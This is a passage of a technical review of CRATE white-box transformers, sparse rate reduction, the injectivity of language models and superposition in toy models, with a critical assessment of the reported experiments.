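$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid \tilde z] = \tilde z + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log q(\tilde z),$$

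where $q$ is the density of the noisy vectors. The gradient points to where vectors are more common. When the clean vectors lie on subspaces and the noise is small, that is towards the nearest subspace.

Yu and colleagues prove that a compression step in the encoder, which lowers the coding rate $R^c$, moves tokens in the same direction as a denoising step. The proof assumes that noise is vanishingly small and that each token's subspace is drawn independently and with equal probability, which is surely not true of neighbouring patches of a photograph. Denoising in many small steps has a known reversal, so under these assumptions the decoder can take the same steps as the encoder with the opposite sign.

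In continuous time, the denoising process can be inverted at any point before the end, because it only reaches the subspace at $t = T$. With a single subspace and initial noise variance $T$, a token's offset from the subspace at time $t$ is its initial offset multiplied by $\sqrt{(T-t)/T}$. When 99.99% of the noise variance has been removed, an offset of 0.08 has shrunk to 0.0008, and the decoder can recover it by multiplying by 100. But if the offset is rounded to three decimals, 0.0008 becomes 0.001 and the decoder returns 0.1. At $t = T$ the offset is zero and cannot be recovered.

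A network with a limited number of layers has to take larger steps, which adds another error. For one token with a single coordinate $z$, and the constant in the formula set to 1, $R^c = \tfrac12\ln(1+z^2)$ and its slope is $z/(1+z^2)$. With a step size of 0.5, the encoder moves $z = 1$ to 0.75. The decoder uses the slope at 0.75 to reverse the step, so it arrives at 0.99 instead of 1.

Each encoder layer also has a sparsifying step, which sets some entries to zero. The decoder first multiplies by a learned matrix to undo this step approximately, then applies the reversed compression step. Based on the derivation, the decoder could reuse the encoder's matrices in mirrored order, but Yu and colleagues let it learn separate ones because matching layers are only approximate inverses of each other.

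### Filling in masked images

Pai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Completion via Structured Diffusion with White-Box Transformers*, tested this design as a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs a whole image from a version with most of its patches hidden. They trained a model with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers on ImageNet-1K, dividing each image into 196 patches. In measurements on 10,000 images, the representation generally became more compressed and sparser from layer to layer, as intended.

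With 75% of the patches hidden, CRATE's reconstructions looked about as good as those of a standard masked autoencoder, though CRATE had 44.6 million parameters and the standard model had 143.8 million. Yu and colleagues report an average reconstruction loss on validation images of 0.303 for CRATE and 0.267 for the standard model, so CRATE's loss was about 13% higher.

Pai and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations, which shows how much a single linear layer can read from them. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

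| Dataset | CRATE, 44.6M parameters | Standard, 47.6M | Standard, 143.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 68.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 61.8 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 46.2 | 51.8 | 80.1 |

Pai and colleagues call these results competitive with much larger models. The middle column seems the fairer comparison, and the standard model does better there on three of the four datasets. It does better on all four when the whole network is trained further on each dataset. The gap might shrink with more tuning, since CRATE was not heavily tuned. Still, these results show no sign that the derived structure makes the representation easier to read linearly.

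The reconstruction loss also does not measure invertibility directly. A representation could preserve every visible patch perfectly and still have a high loss, because the hidden patches were never in the input. Learning what images usually look like helps lower the loss, which makes the task closer to the programme's aim of learning the data distribution.

### Invertible and useless

A random rotation of an image's pixel vector is perfectly invertible but explains nothing about the image. Rotating a representation also leaves its reconstruction error unchanged, because the decoder can reverse the rotation.

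Short codes don't help by themselves either. A scheme could number the roughly 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1K and have the decoder look up each number in a table. Every training image would then have a 21-bit code and be recovered perfectly, but the codes would have no structure and the scheme would fail on new images. Successful decoding is informative only when it is tested on new inputs, with a decoder that can't store the answers.

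### Language models may already be injective

Many steps in an ordinary transformer lose information when applied to arbitrary vectors. But a transformer's inputs are sequences of tokens, and there are only finitely many up to a given length. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token.

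The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the prompts different vectors, for instance by having an attention head copy the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore give both prompts the same vector with probability zero. A gradient step can't map a set of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

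The theorem requires smooth activation functions and covers gradient descent with full or partial batches, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam. A bigger limitation is that it assumes exact real numbers. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 131,000 tokens, and specifying an arbitrary prompt of that length takes about 2.2 million bits, at about 17 bits per token. Its last-token vector holds only 131,072 bits, in 4,096 entries of 32 bits each. On a real computer, many long prompts must therefore share a vector, although most of them would be gibberish.

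The experiments support the claim for shorter prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any model. The smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every possible token to each. This gave 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

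They also recovered prompts exactly with an algorithm called SIPIT, which goes through a prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one makes the model produce the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. But SIPIT needs the vector at every position, so recovering 20 tokens takes 20 vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

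This matters for privacy, since anyone who obtains these stored activations and the model can read the user's text. It matters much less for judging representations, because the theorem already holds for an untrained model with random weights. Even a single real number can be an injective representation of the whole prompt, if we number the tokens from 00001 and write the numbers one after another behind a decimal point.

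Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information about the prompt in the activations, the information is still there. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the next layer can't use information in the 500th decimal place. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical criterion and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a function that inverts it.

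### What the decoder adds

The coding rate's tolerance $\epsilon$ makes the difference between injectivity and useful recovery precise. Two prompts whose representations are 0.62 apart pass the injectivity test, but they could share a code when $\epsilon = 1$.

Requiring approximate inversion constrains a representation when the error tolerance is fixed, the decoder is limited and the inversion is tested on new inputs. It rules out the classifier that gives every apple the same code, and it can reveal that a subspace has too few dimensions. It can't distinguish a representation from its rotations, so evidence for sparse or axis-aligned features has to come from elsewhere. Similarly, a low reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder doesn't show that its atoms are the features the network uses.

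## A transformer derived from the goal

Yu and colleagues designed CRATE so that each layer would slightly increase sparse rate reduction. The whole expression is too hard to improve at once, so they split each layer in two. The first half lowers $R^c$, the coding rate of the tokens within the subspaces. The second half handles the other two terms, the penalty on nonzero entries and the coding rate $R$ of all tokens together.

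The derivation fixes only the form of the computation. The numbers in the matrices come from ordinary training, for example on classifying images, and the training loss does not include sparse rate reduction. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a trained CRATE optimizes sparse rate reduction as designed.

### From compression to attention

Transformers move information between tokens through attention. An ordinary attention head has three learned matrices, which turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, and a softmax function converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then returns the weighted sum of the values. Several heads run in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results.

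CRATE's version starts from the slope of $R^c$. As before, the columns of $Z$ are the $n$ tokens, $U_k$ is a basis of the $k$-th subspace, and $p$ is the dimension of each subspace. With $\beta = p/(n\epsilon^2)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla R^c = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_kU_k^\top Z\left(I + \beta(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right)^{-1}.$$

Within each subspace, this gradient is the residual from predicting each token from the others by a form of linear regression. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves each token towards its prediction, so the tokens take fewer bits to encode together.

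The exact gradient needs one matrix inverse per subspace, which is too expensive for a large network. Yu and colleagues make three approximations:

1. They replace the inverse $(I + A)^{-1}$ with $I - A$, the start of a series. This is like replacing $1/(1+a)$ with $1-a$. At $a = 0.1$ the two values are 0.91 and 0.90, but at $a = 4$ they are 0.2 and −3.
2. The gradient now contains the products $(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$, which measure how similar the tokens look within subspace $k$. Tokens should help to predict only tokens from their own subspace, so Yu and colleagues apply a softmax to these products, which gives similar tokens most of the weight.
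3. They replace $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z$ with $Z$. This is exact if the subspaces are orthogonal and together fill the whole space.

A step of size $\kappa$ against the approximate gradient is then

$$Z^{\ell+1/2} = (1-\kappa\beta)Z^\ell + \kappa\beta^2\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_k\,(U_k^\top Z^\ell)\,\mathrm{softmax}\left((U_k^\top Z^\ell)^\top(U_k^\top Z^\ell)\right).$$

The superscript $\ell$ counts layers, and $\ell + 1/2$ means halfway through one. The sum has the form of multi-head attention with one head per subspace. Each head's query, key and value matrices all equal $U_k^\top$, and the output matrix consists of the bases $U_k$.

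The layer that Yu and colleagues built differs from this formula in two ways. It keeps the whole of $Z^\ell$ instead of shrinking it by $1-\kappa\beta$, and it replaces the bases in the output with a separate learned matrix $W$:

$$Z^{\ell+1/2} = Z^\ell + W\begin{bmatrix}(U_1^\top Z^\ell)\,\mathrm{softmax}\left((U_1^\top Z^\ell)^\top(U_1^\top Z^\ell)\right)\\ \vdots\\ (U_K^\top Z^\ell)\,\mathrm{softmax}\left((U_K^\top Z^\ell)^\top(U_K^\top Z^\ell)\right)\end{bmatrix}.$$

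They introduced $W$ because it made training much faster. It also raised CRATE-Base's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.3% with the derived output matrix to 70.8% with the learned one. But the derivation does not determine $W$, so a trained layer is not guaranteed to move the tokens in the direction that lowers $R^c$.

The first CRATE paper also derives an attention-like formula from denoising. Yu and colleagues consider a single token $z$ with a little Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and approximate the best estimate of the clean token by $\sum_k w_kU_kU_k^\top z$, where the weights $w_k$ are the softmax of $\lVert U_k^\top z\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The subspace that captures most of the token gets most of the weight. This softmax weights the heads, whereas the softmax in a CRATE layer weights the tokens within each head. The denoising argument therefore supports the general form of attention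 more than the particular formula in the CRATE layer.

### One step of sparse coding

The second half of the layer should make the tokens sparse while keeping $R$ high. The gradient of $R$ involves another inverse that takes a lot of computation, so Yu and colleagues avoid using it. They assume a dictionary $D$ with as many atoms as the layer has neurons and almost no overlap between atoms. Multiplying by such a matrix is nearly a rotation, which leaves $R$ almost unchanged. The layer can then look for a sparse code $A$ that satisfies $Z^{\ell+1/2} \approx DA$ and pass on $A$ in place of the tokens. This step is meant only to preserve $R$, even though the objective is to increase it.

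To find a sparse code with nonnegative entries, one can minimise

$$\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1 + \tfrac12\lVert Z^{\ell+1/2} - DA\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } A \geq 0.$$

The standard method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Each iteration moves $A$ a little in the direction that reduces the squared error, subtracts a small threshold from every entry, and sets negative entries to zero. A CRATE layer performs a single iteration, with the tokens themselves as the starting guess:

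$$Z^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(Z^{\ell+1/2} + \eta D^\top(Z^{\ell+1/2} - DZ^{\ell+1/2}) - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones. This step replaces the feedforward block of an ordinary transformer, which also applies matrices and a nonlinearity to each token separately.

CRATE aligns features with neurons by using a square dictionary, which has one atom per neuron. Each entry of the code corresponds to one atom, so if the code is accurate, each neuron of the new representation represents one atom. But a layer with 768 neurons has only 768 atoms, which is too few if the data contain more features.

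One step moves a token only part of the way to its sparse code. For example, with two neurons and the atoms $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the token $(1.41, 1.41)$ is twice the first atom, so its code should be close to $(2,0)$. With Yu and colleagues' default settings, $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, one step gives $(1.46, 1.26)$. Repeating the step with the same target would eventually give $(1.9, 0)$, but each layer takes only one step, and the next layer has a different dictionary.

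The threshold $\eta\lambda$ is only 0.01, so most zeros probably come from the rule that sets negative entries to zero. The penalty seems to matter little for accuracy. When Yu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 70.5% and 70.8%. Allowing negative entries and raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowered it to 67.6%. The block is useful, since removing it entirely reduced accuracy to 61.9%.

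Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous justification for using sparse coding in this half of the layer. In an appendix, they derive a similar step directly from the objective, assuming orthogonal tokens of length 1. This version multiplies the rotated tokens by a number slightly larger than 1, which raises $R$, and then applies the threshold. The classifier using this more carefully derived step reached 68.6%, slightly worse than the original.

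### Measuring the layers

Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet images through a trained CRATE-Small to check whether its layers compress and sparsify. At each layer they measured $R^c$ after the attention step and the share of nonzero entries after the ISTA step. Both fell from layer to layer in most cases. The share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, an increase they attribute to the linear classifier that follows it. CRATE models of other sizes showed the same pattern.

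They also measured CRATE-Base at different points in training. Before training, the layers did little to improve either quantity, but they became much more effective as training went on, even though the training loss does not reward compression or sparsity. In a standard vision transformer (ViT), the two quantities did not fall steadily.

A lower $R^c$ in a later layer could mean smaller matrices rather than more compressed tokens, because each layer's $R^c$ uses that layer's own matrices $U_k$, and training does not keep their columns at length 1. Yu and colleagues also did not report $R$, the term that guards against collapse. If all tokens moved towards the same few directions, $R^c$ and the number of nonzero entries could both fall while the representation got worse.

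### Does the attention step compress?

*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) tested this directly by comparing $R^c$ before and after a single attention step, using the same subspaces both times. The step increased $R^c$.

Their test used 196 random tokens with 384 entries each. It had 12 attention layers with 6 heads and no ISTA steps. The matrices $U_k$ were random and orthonormal, and the test used the derived output matrix instead of the learned $W$. Every layer raised the coding rate it was supposed to lower, and the rate generally kept rising with depth.

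Hu and colleagues blame the missing factor $1-\kappa\beta$. Write each $\log$ in $R^c$ as the start of a Taylor series around 1:

$$\log x \approx (x-1) - \tfrac12(x-1)^2.$$

Here $x$ is an eigenvalue of $I + \beta(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$, and compression means making these eigenvalues smaller. The first-order term, $x-1$, decreases as $x$ falls towards 1. The second-order term is negative, so minimising it alone makes $x$ larger. The shrinking factor comes from the first-order term. The built layer leaves this factor out, and what remains makes the eigenvalues larger.

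In their test, descending along the exact gradient lowered $R^c$, but descending along the expansion still raised it, even with the first-order term included. This is probably because the series works only for eigenvalues close to 1. If the random tokens had entries of variance 1, the relevant eigenvalues would lie roughly between 37 and 485. At such values the approximate gradient points the wrong way, just as $1-a$ has the wrong sign when $a = 4$.

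The softmax changes this calculation because it keeps the weights bounded. Suppose two tokens of length 1 lie at 60 degrees to each other in a plane, with one head that covers the plane and $\beta = \kappa = 1$:

| | Angle between tokens | $R^c$ in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attention step | 60° | 0.66 |
| After the derived step, with shrinking | 16° | 0.47 |
| After the step without shrinking | 40° | 1.26 |
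| The same, with both tokens rescaled to length 1 | 40° | 0.61 |

The derived step compresses the two tokens by replacing each with a weighted average of both. Without the shrinking factor, the tokens move closer together in direction but also become longer, and the extra length raises the coding rate more than the smaller angle lowers it. Rescaling the tokens removes the extra length and brings the coding rate below its starting value.

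Trained CRATE models rescale their tokens with a layer normalisation before each half of every layer. The attention-only test applied the update without this normalisation. The objection therefore holds for the formula, but it doesn't show that attention expands the tokens in a complete network. The learned matrix $W$ makes this even harder to determine from the formula, since training could give it any sign or direction.

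### Which output matrix works best?

Hu and colleagues also trained several versions of the network on CIFAR-10, changing only how the attention step ends. One version subtracts the attention term instead of adding it, which should lower $R^c$ and so follow the objective more closely.

| End of the attention step | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Derived output matrix, result added | 76.9% |
| Fixed random output matrix | 80.7% |
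| Derived output matrix, result subtracted | 81.5% |
| No output matrix | 83.2% |
| Derived output matrix, transposed | 85.5% |
| Learned output matrix, as in CRATE | 86.7% |

The derived matrix did worse than every alternative, including a random matrix. Changing its sign gained 4.6 percentage points, which supports the idea that reducing $R^c$ helps. But transposing the matrix gained more, even though the transpose has no interpretation as compression. The learned matrix has the advantage of more parameters, 5.7 million instead of 3.9 million.

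These results make it hard to attribute CRATE's accuracy to its derivation. The derivation gives the general layout and the shared query, key and value matrix, but the best-performing output matrix is learned in training.

### The objective in complete networks

For complete networks, with ISTA steps and layer normalisation, the evidence is more favourable to Yu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues computed

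$$\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 + R^c(Z) - R(Z)$$

at every layer, with $\lambda = 0.1$. This is sparse rate reduction with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In randomly initialised networks it fell almost steadily over the first 9 of 12 layers and then rose. This happened in all four versions they examined, including the one with the derived output matrix. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ReLU in the ISTA step may also compress the tokens.

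The measure then worsened during training, rising at every layer except the last few in the version with the derived matrix. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the untrained layers compressing too much and discarding useful information, which training gradually restores.

This seems to contradict the finding that training makes CRATE's layers more effective, but the two groups measured different things. Yu and colleagues tracked $R^c$ and sparsity separately on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues tracked the combined measure, including $R$, on the much smaller CIFAR datasets. The combined measure also doesn't show which term changed. For 196 tokens of 384 entries, each additional percentage point of nonzero entries adds about 75 to the measure by the formula, so denser activations may account for much of the rise. Plotting the three terms separately for the same trained model would help settle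 this.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts how well a network generalises. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, learning rates, widths, dropout settings and output matrices, stopping each one when its training loss reached 0.01. They then compared the measure, averaged over layers, with the gap between validation and training loss, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is 1 if two quantities rank the networks in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

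For networks of width 384 the correlation was 0.445, so the two orders agreed for about 72% of pairs. This was the highest of the 23 measures they compared, followed closely by the inverse of the classification margin at 0.415. For width 768 the correlation was 0.407, again the highest overall. But when they varied one setting at a time and averaged the resulting correlations, a measure based on the flatness of the loss had a higher correlation at this width, 0.409 against 0.313.

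A correlation across networks can't establish causation, though Hu and colleagues describe this one as evidence about a causal relationship. Adding the measure to the training loss is a better test because it intervenes on the measured quantity. When they applied this loss term to the last layer, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.6% with the derived output matrix, but only from 86.67% to 86.79% for standard CRATE, a gain that could easily be chance. Applying it to a random layer at each step reduced standard CRATE's accuracy to 85.4%.

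There is moderate evidence that a better value of the objective is associated with better generalisation within this family of networks. Hu and colleagues note that the result does not carry over easily to ordinary transformers, because the measure isn't properly defined when queries, keys and values have separate matrices. The same problem affects Yu and colleagues' comparison with a standard vision transformer.

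### Accuracy and loss

Yu and colleagues tested CRATE in several standard training setups. The table gives the number of parameters in brackets:

| Test | CRATE | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K accuracy | 70.8% (22.8M) | 72.4% (22.1M) |
| The same, after pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 79.5% (38.8M) | 85.8% (102.6M) |
| Linear classifier on features learned with DINO | 67.4% (22.8M) | 75.6% (22.1M) |
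| Average score on GLUE | 74.4 (61M) | 77.5 (41M) |
| Average loss in predicting text (lower is better) | 4.61 (60M) | 4.25 (64M) |

The first row fits the paper's description of CRATE as only slightly worse than standard models. But making CRATE larger helped little. CRATE-Large, with 77.6 million parameters, reached 71.3%, while the smallest standard model reached 71.5% with 5.7 million.

The gap is wider for DINO, which trains a network without labels by making it give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. Part of this gap may come from shorter training, since the CRATE models trained for 100 epochs, compared with 400 to 800 in the official DINO implementation.

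Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with versions of BERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The averages over all tasks understate BERT's advantage because they include WNLI, a very small task on which CRATE scored 56.3 and the 41-million-parameter BERT scored 30.1. Yu and colleagues found that BERT's WNLI score depends heavily on the sequence length. Without WNLI, the averages are about 77 for CRATE, 83 for the 41-million-parameter BERT, and 86 for the 110-million-parameter BERT.

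The last row measures how well the models predict the next token on four text datasets, without further training on three of them. A difference of 0.36 nats means CRATE typically gave the correct token about 30% less probability than GPT-2 did. The full-size GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an average loss of 3.87. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 gave "Mary" a probability of 59%, while CRATE gave it 28%, slightly less than "the".

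In another experiment, on image classification, Yu and colleagues replaced the two halves of the CRATE layer with their standard counterparts, separately and together. The models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. CRATE scored 74.2% on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy rose to 77.8% with standard attention, 79.2% with a standard feedforward block, and 80.9% with both. Both derived parts therefore reduced accuracy, and the sparsifying step, which the feedforward block replaced, reduced it more.

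### A larger dictionary

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, also suspected the sparsifying step. A standard feedforward block has eight times as many parameters as CRATE's square dictionary. Their version of the network, CRATE-α, makes three changes to this block:

1. The dictionary has four times as many atoms as the layer has neurons, for example 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions. Two ISTA steps, starting from zero, compute the code.
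2. A second dictionary, $\hat D$, turns the code back into a vector of the original size. At first the same dictionary did both jobs.
3. The block adds its result to the tokens instead of replacing them.

The complete block computes

$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top Z^{\ell+1/2} - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}),$$
$$A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(A_1 - \eta D^\top(DA_1 - Z^{\ell+1/2}) - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right),$$
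$$Z^{\ell+1} = Z^{\ell+1/2} + \hat D A_2.$$

In a comparison using large image patches, the original CRATE scored 68.5% on ImageNet-1K. The larger dictionary added 5.3 points, the second dictionary 2.0 and the addition 0.7, bringing the score to 76.5%. With the smallest patches, CRATE-α-Base reached 83.2%, compared with 79.5% for the best earlier CRATE model, and CRATE-α-Large reached 85.1%. Increasing the model's size improved accuracy much more than it had in the original CRATE.

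Yang and colleagues also trained a "Huge" version on pairs of images and captions. It classified 72.3% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 points more than the Large version. A standard transformer of the same size scored higher.

Yang and colleagues say the changes preserve CRATE's mathematical interpretability. But the new block is close to an ordinary feedforward block, which multiplies the tokens by a wide matrix, applies a nonlinearity, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the tokens. The first ISTA step is already a ReLU layer of this kind, and the main difference is the second step. With two separate dictionaries, CRATE-α also has about as many parameters in this block as a standard transformer. The experiments don't separate the benefit of an overcomplete dictionary from the benefit of extra parameters.

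The changes also confine the sparse code to the inside of the block. In the original CRATE, the next layer receives the sparse code directly, with one neuron per atom. In CRATE-α, the sparse code has four entries for every neuron. The block then compresses the code back to the original width and adds it to the tokens, so the tokens need not be sparse along the neuron axes. CRATE-α scales better, but the representation passed between layers no longer has one neuron per atom.

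On text, CRATE-α only partly closed the gap between the original CRATE and GPT-2. On the OpenWebText dataset, its loss was 3.28 with 57 million parameters and 3.14 with 120 million, compared with 3.37 for the original CRATE and 2.85 for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Yang and colleagues ran out of time and completed only 80% of the planned training for the smaller CRATE-α model and 55% for the larger, so longer training might have reduced the losses further.

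Text raises another difficulty for the derivation. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, but the gradient of $R^c$ for each token depends on all the others, including later ones. For their text model, Yu and colleagues simply added the mask from GPT models, which sets the attention weights for later tokens to zero. The 2026 edition of the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues adds a derivation of a causal CRATE, in which each token depends only on itself and earlier tokens.

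## More features than dimensions: where superposition conflicts with the goal

CRATE's square dictionary has too few atoms when the data contain more features than the layer has neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied what an ordinary network does in that situation. They generated the features themselves, so they knew what the features were, and they used networks small enough to understand by inspecting the weights.

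### The toy model

An input is a list $x$ of $N$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $d$ numbers, with $d < N$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ holds a learned bias for each feature. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the squared error in feature $i$.

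Without the ReLU, the network does much the same as principal component analysis. It gives the $d$ most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. The loss of this linear version is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i^\top w_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls when the network represents another feature, and the second rises when that feature's direction overlaps with those of other features. In the linear network, representing an extra feature never lowers the first sum enough to offset the interference it adds to the second.

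The ReLU changes this because it sets negative readings to zero. When only one feature is active, every feature whose direction has a negative cosine with it gets a negative reading, so zero is the correct value. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too, but it also shrinks the true ones. With five features in two dimensions, a network trained with every feature always active kept the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

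### When sharing pays

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works out the smallest case exactly, with two features sharing one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability $p$ and has strength 1 when present. Their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The readings $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ are correct unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel and both readings are zero.

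Both features are present with probability $p^2$, and the network then makes two errors, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Keeping one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing the dimension is therefore better when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

With the ReLU decoder, the explained share of each feature's variance approaches 100% as the features become rarer, while the best linear decoder of $h$ explains 50% however rare they are.

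Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of the second feature. The network either did not represent it, represented it in the opposite direction to the first, or used the whole dimension for it. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, as in a phase change.

With more features, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension feature $i$ has to itself by

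$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i^\top w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature that is orthogonal to all others has $D_i = 1$, and each member of an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/2$. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Many of these shapes lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape.

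That is close to what Yu and colleagues describe, where the subspaces are orthogonal and features crowd together only inside them. But Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly specific to the toy model, and call some of the structure "too elegant to be true". A related model with a different loss, which Scherlis and others studied in 2022, tends to produce one large block of overlapping features instead.

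### From single neurons to pairs

This model has no preferred neuron axes, because rotating $h$ leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged. To see whether features would align with neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, on the hidden layer. They used ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity, and looked at the best one.

With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were active at least half of the time. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several. Once features were active 4% of the time or less, a different pair of neurons represented each feature, using all ten possible pairs, and every neuron was polysemantic.

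The hidden ReLU in this experiment restricts the code but isn't needed for the task, a weakness that Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran another experiment in which 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which does require the ReLU. The network again moved from dedicated to shared neurons as the features became rarer.

So rarity helps alignment when there are enough neurons, because an $\ell^1$ penalty aligns rare features most easily. When there are too few, rarity hinders alignment by making it worthwhile for features to share neurons.

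### Larger layers

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features and an average of 50 active at once. In narrow layers, the network represented some features well and dropped the rest almost completely, even though all the features were statistically identical. Wider layers represented more features, until every feature had a direction.

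The width at which this happens grows like $k\log(N/k)$, where $k$ is the average number of active features. Here that width is $50\ln 200 \approx 265$, up to a constant factor. Below it, widening the layer barely reduces the loss, and above it the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first.

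Guo and colleagues found at every width that the layer represented more features than it had dimensions. The narrow layers dropped some features but still superposed the rest, so the represented features were never all orthogonal.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how large the advantage can be in a similar model, whose decoder raises each reading to an odd power $q$ instead of applying a ReLU. Orthogonal directions reduce the loss by an amount proportional to $pd$. If features are rare enough ($p$ below about $d^{-q}$) and numerous enough ($N > d^q$), the best overlapping directions reduce it by an amount proportional to $pd^q$. With $q = 3$ and ten dimensions, the reduction is about 100 times as large, up to constants that the proof does not determine. With $q = 1$, the decoder is linear and the advantage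 disappears.

### What it takes to read the features back

A network gains from storing extra features only if later layers can read them. The width this requires depends on the decoder. This table gives the required width for $N$ features, of which $k$ are active. It omits constants, and the rows with $k^2$ also omit logarithms.

| Decoder | Width needed | What the decoder recovers |
|---|---|---|
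| One fixed linear map | $k^2$ | Every strength, within a fixed error |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU, for every combination | $k^2$ | Which features are active |
| The same, for nearly every random combination | $k\log N$ | Which features are active |
| Sparse optimisation | $k\log(N/k)$ | Every strength, exactly |

The first row comes from Garg and others (2026), as reported in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Earlier arguments from mutual coherence had shown only that one method of proof needs a width of order $k^2$. Garg and others proved that every linear map needs nearly that much, even if one designs the feature directions and the map together. This lower bound holds when $k$ grows no faster than $\log N$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the required width, which depends on the number of available features only through its logarithm.

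The rows with a ReLU come from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* and apply to features that are either on or off and have well-spread directions. The paper illustrates the problem with colours, representing red, green and blue as three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. White contains all three equally, so the vectors sum to zero, which is also the vector for black. If every colour contains at most two of the three, each vector stands for only one colour.

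Sparse optimisation gives the best guarantee but usually takes many iterations. An ordinary layer has only one linear map and one nonlinearity, and a CRATE layer takes one or two steps of such an algorithm, so the middle rows are probably the most relevant to what the next layer can extract.

A network needs more width to compute new features than to store existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs of pairs of features. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, a width of $d$ allows at most about $d^2/\log d$ outputs. This is far fewer than the exponential number of features a layer can store, but still more than $d$ when $d$ is large.

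### Overlap that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap, treated above as a drawback, can also be useful when features are correlated.

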